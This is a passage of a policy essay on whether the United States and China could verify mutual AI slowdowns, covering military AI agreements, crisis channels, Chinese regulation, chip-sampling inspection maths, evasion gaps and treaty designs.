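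The military understanding goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it may still change little. The governments would have to decide which operations are major and how much a human must do, since even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine unless both sides set clear limits first.

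The incident channel could be useful sooner. Washington could use it to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an intrusion by a company's stray AI agents. But *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether the two sides have defined an "incident" and who will answer on each side. The channel would also work only if both sides used it, and China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A new working group on military crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November 2026.

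This shows both governments want to avoid accidents, but it isn't evidence that China would slow down. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in that lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

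### What Chinese rules limit

Beijing has been willing to slow its own companies. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the whole public until the end of August, after officials had approved it. Meanwhile, ChatGPT was spreading around the world. China has also required companies to register certain recommendation algorithms since 2022 and to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Since the government could hold back a product for five months, it could probably also enforce a slowdown on its companies if it wanted one.

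China's domestic AI rules don't show that it would match US restraint. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, such as a developer training an unreleased model or a military institute using one. An agreement on strategic AI would have to cover these systems. The measures also serve political control, so Beijing has a reason to enforce them that wouldn't apply to a limit on computing power.

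China signed the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg say the organisation would let Beijing set the rules and gain access to technology. The Cairo Review puts more weight on technical work, and describes a network of Chinese safety organisations, introduced in Paris in February 2025, that studies how to test models. Both accounts could be right, since a country can want influence over the rules and also fear accidents.

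China's weapons diplomacy is more direct evidence of how it handles strategic limits. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on responsible military AI, but China declined to.

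### What an inspector could see

Large training runs leave physical traces. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so a month-long run of $10^{26}$ operations on 100,000 of them needs around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city (author's arithmetic). Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but the images don't show what the chips are computing, and the same chips couldn't easily be identified if they were spread over ten smaller sites.

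Chips are easier to count than most dual-use equipment because so few factories make the advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check where it was. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to check how owners use them:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run and declares it.
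3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that their fingerprints match a declared run, repeating parts of the training if necessary.

If a secret run uses a fraction $f$ of all the chips and inspectors examine $n$ at random, their chance of finding at least one that took part is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

Suppose a country has a million registered chips. If a secret run uses 100,000 of them, inspectors need to examine only 44 chips at random for a 99 per cent chance of catching it. If it uses 10,000, they need to examine 459. Such small samples are enough because the chips are on a list and their fingerprints are hard to forge. Sampling would miss a run on smuggled chips, or on Chinese chips that were never listed. Washington already has trouble tracing smuggled American chips, and it would know less about what Chinese factories produce.

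Embedded evaluators could learn things that satellite images and chip records don't show, such as how capable an unreleased model is and whether it is helping to build the next one. American companies have begun to let them in. But an American evaluator at DeepSeek, or a Chinese one at Anthropic, would also learn valuable methods, and each government would suspect the other's evaluators of spying. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and share the results, but Washington would then have to believe that a Chinese evaluator could report a breach that Beijing wanted to hide.

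The 1987 missile treaty offers a compromise. For 13 years, American inspectors checked what came out of the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk without having free access inside, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could similarly measure a data centre's power use and cable traffic, and count the chips going in and out, without reading the model's code.

### What would stay hidden

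Better algorithms weaken any limit on compute. Suppose, for illustration, that new methods cut the compute needed for a given level of skill by two-thirds each year. A model that takes a month to train on 100,000 chips today would need only about 11,000 chips after two years, so the limit would have to fall and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. The methods themselves would be hard to control, because researchers can carry them in their heads.

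New training techniques also make compliance harder to check. The first stage of training usually needs thousands of closely connected chips, but the practice attempts in reinforcement learning can run at scattered sites and look like ordinary service to customers. An inspector who watched only for closely connected chips could miss a growing part of the training.

The use of stolen weights would be even harder to detect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A country that stole it would skip the training run that satellites and inspectors are meant to detect, and could run a few copies on a handful of servers. An agreement on training would therefore achieve little unless developers also secured their models.

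Limits on secret cyber tools are probably the hardest to verify. A government can't show a tool to an inspector without revealing the software flaw it exploits, which the rival would then fix. Outsiders can only look for intrusions, and it may take months to find one and longer to establish who was responsible. The 2015 agreement dealt with this by limiting the purpose of hacking instead of the tools. A similar promise might put hospitals or power grids off limits, though a victim would still have to work out whether an intruder in its grid was spying or preparing sabotage.

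### What each form of restraint asks of China

These limits on verification matter more for some kinds of slowdown than for others. The United States could slow down alone while it remains ahead, slow down temporarily on the condition that China takes certain steps, or negotiate a treaty.

| Form of restraint | What China has to do | What Washington has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, within the lead | Nothing | The size of the lead, including unreleased Chinese models |
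| Conditional and reversible | Match a step that outsiders can see | Whether China took the step, and whether it is preparing to stop |
| Mutual, by treaty | Accept legal limits, declare chips and sites, and admit inspectors | Declared sites, and whether there are undeclared ones |

The United States could slow down by less than its lead over China without having to trust China, and Anthropic's delay is a small example. The size of the lead limits how much time this can gain. Even if China treated the pause only as a chance to catch up, the United States could speed up again before losing its whole lead, provided it kept some of that lead in reserve and had good intelligence about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

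Conditional restraint requires more but can start without a treaty. Washington might, for example, have its companies hold off on training runs above a certain size for three months, and offer to extend the period if Chinese developers published safety tests of their strongest models and allowed outsiders to confirm that certain large sites weren't training new ones. Kennedy's promise of June 1963 worked this way. Each side would have to give up something that matters to it, since Chinese companies could easily agree not to start runs they lack the chips for. Each would also have to be able to see within weeks whether the other was complying, because a longer delay would let one side build a lead in secret. If the race is something like a stag hunt, where each country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious, a few successful rounds could make each more confident about the next.

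Gan's model suggests that a reversible slowdown delays a developer less than its size implies. Cutting capability research from 50 to 25 per cent of compute lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to only about 22, because the stock of chips keeps growing and the slower developer reaches each later stage with more of them. By the same figures, a developer that secretly kept to 50 per cent would finish about four months before one that slowed down. Whether that lead is tolerable depends on whether a few months can be decisive, which has long been disputed.

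A treaty could allow the longest slowdown, but it would also require the largest concessions. China would have to disclose where its chips are, including those its army uses, and let foreigners check. It would also have to accept a particular balance of power, and if the treaty froze each country's compute at its present level, China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States. Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than Britain and the United States in 1922, came to resent the limit, and left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

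Equal limits have the opposite problem. No Chinese model known in October 2026 had used more than about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so a common cap of $10^{26}$ would let Chinese developers grow fivefold while it stopped the leading American ones. Dodge and Hochberg are right that such a rule would at first help the country that is behind, even if nobody cheated. Negotiators could set different limits that converge over several years, or trade equal limits for looser chip controls, but Amodei wants to keep those controls tight.
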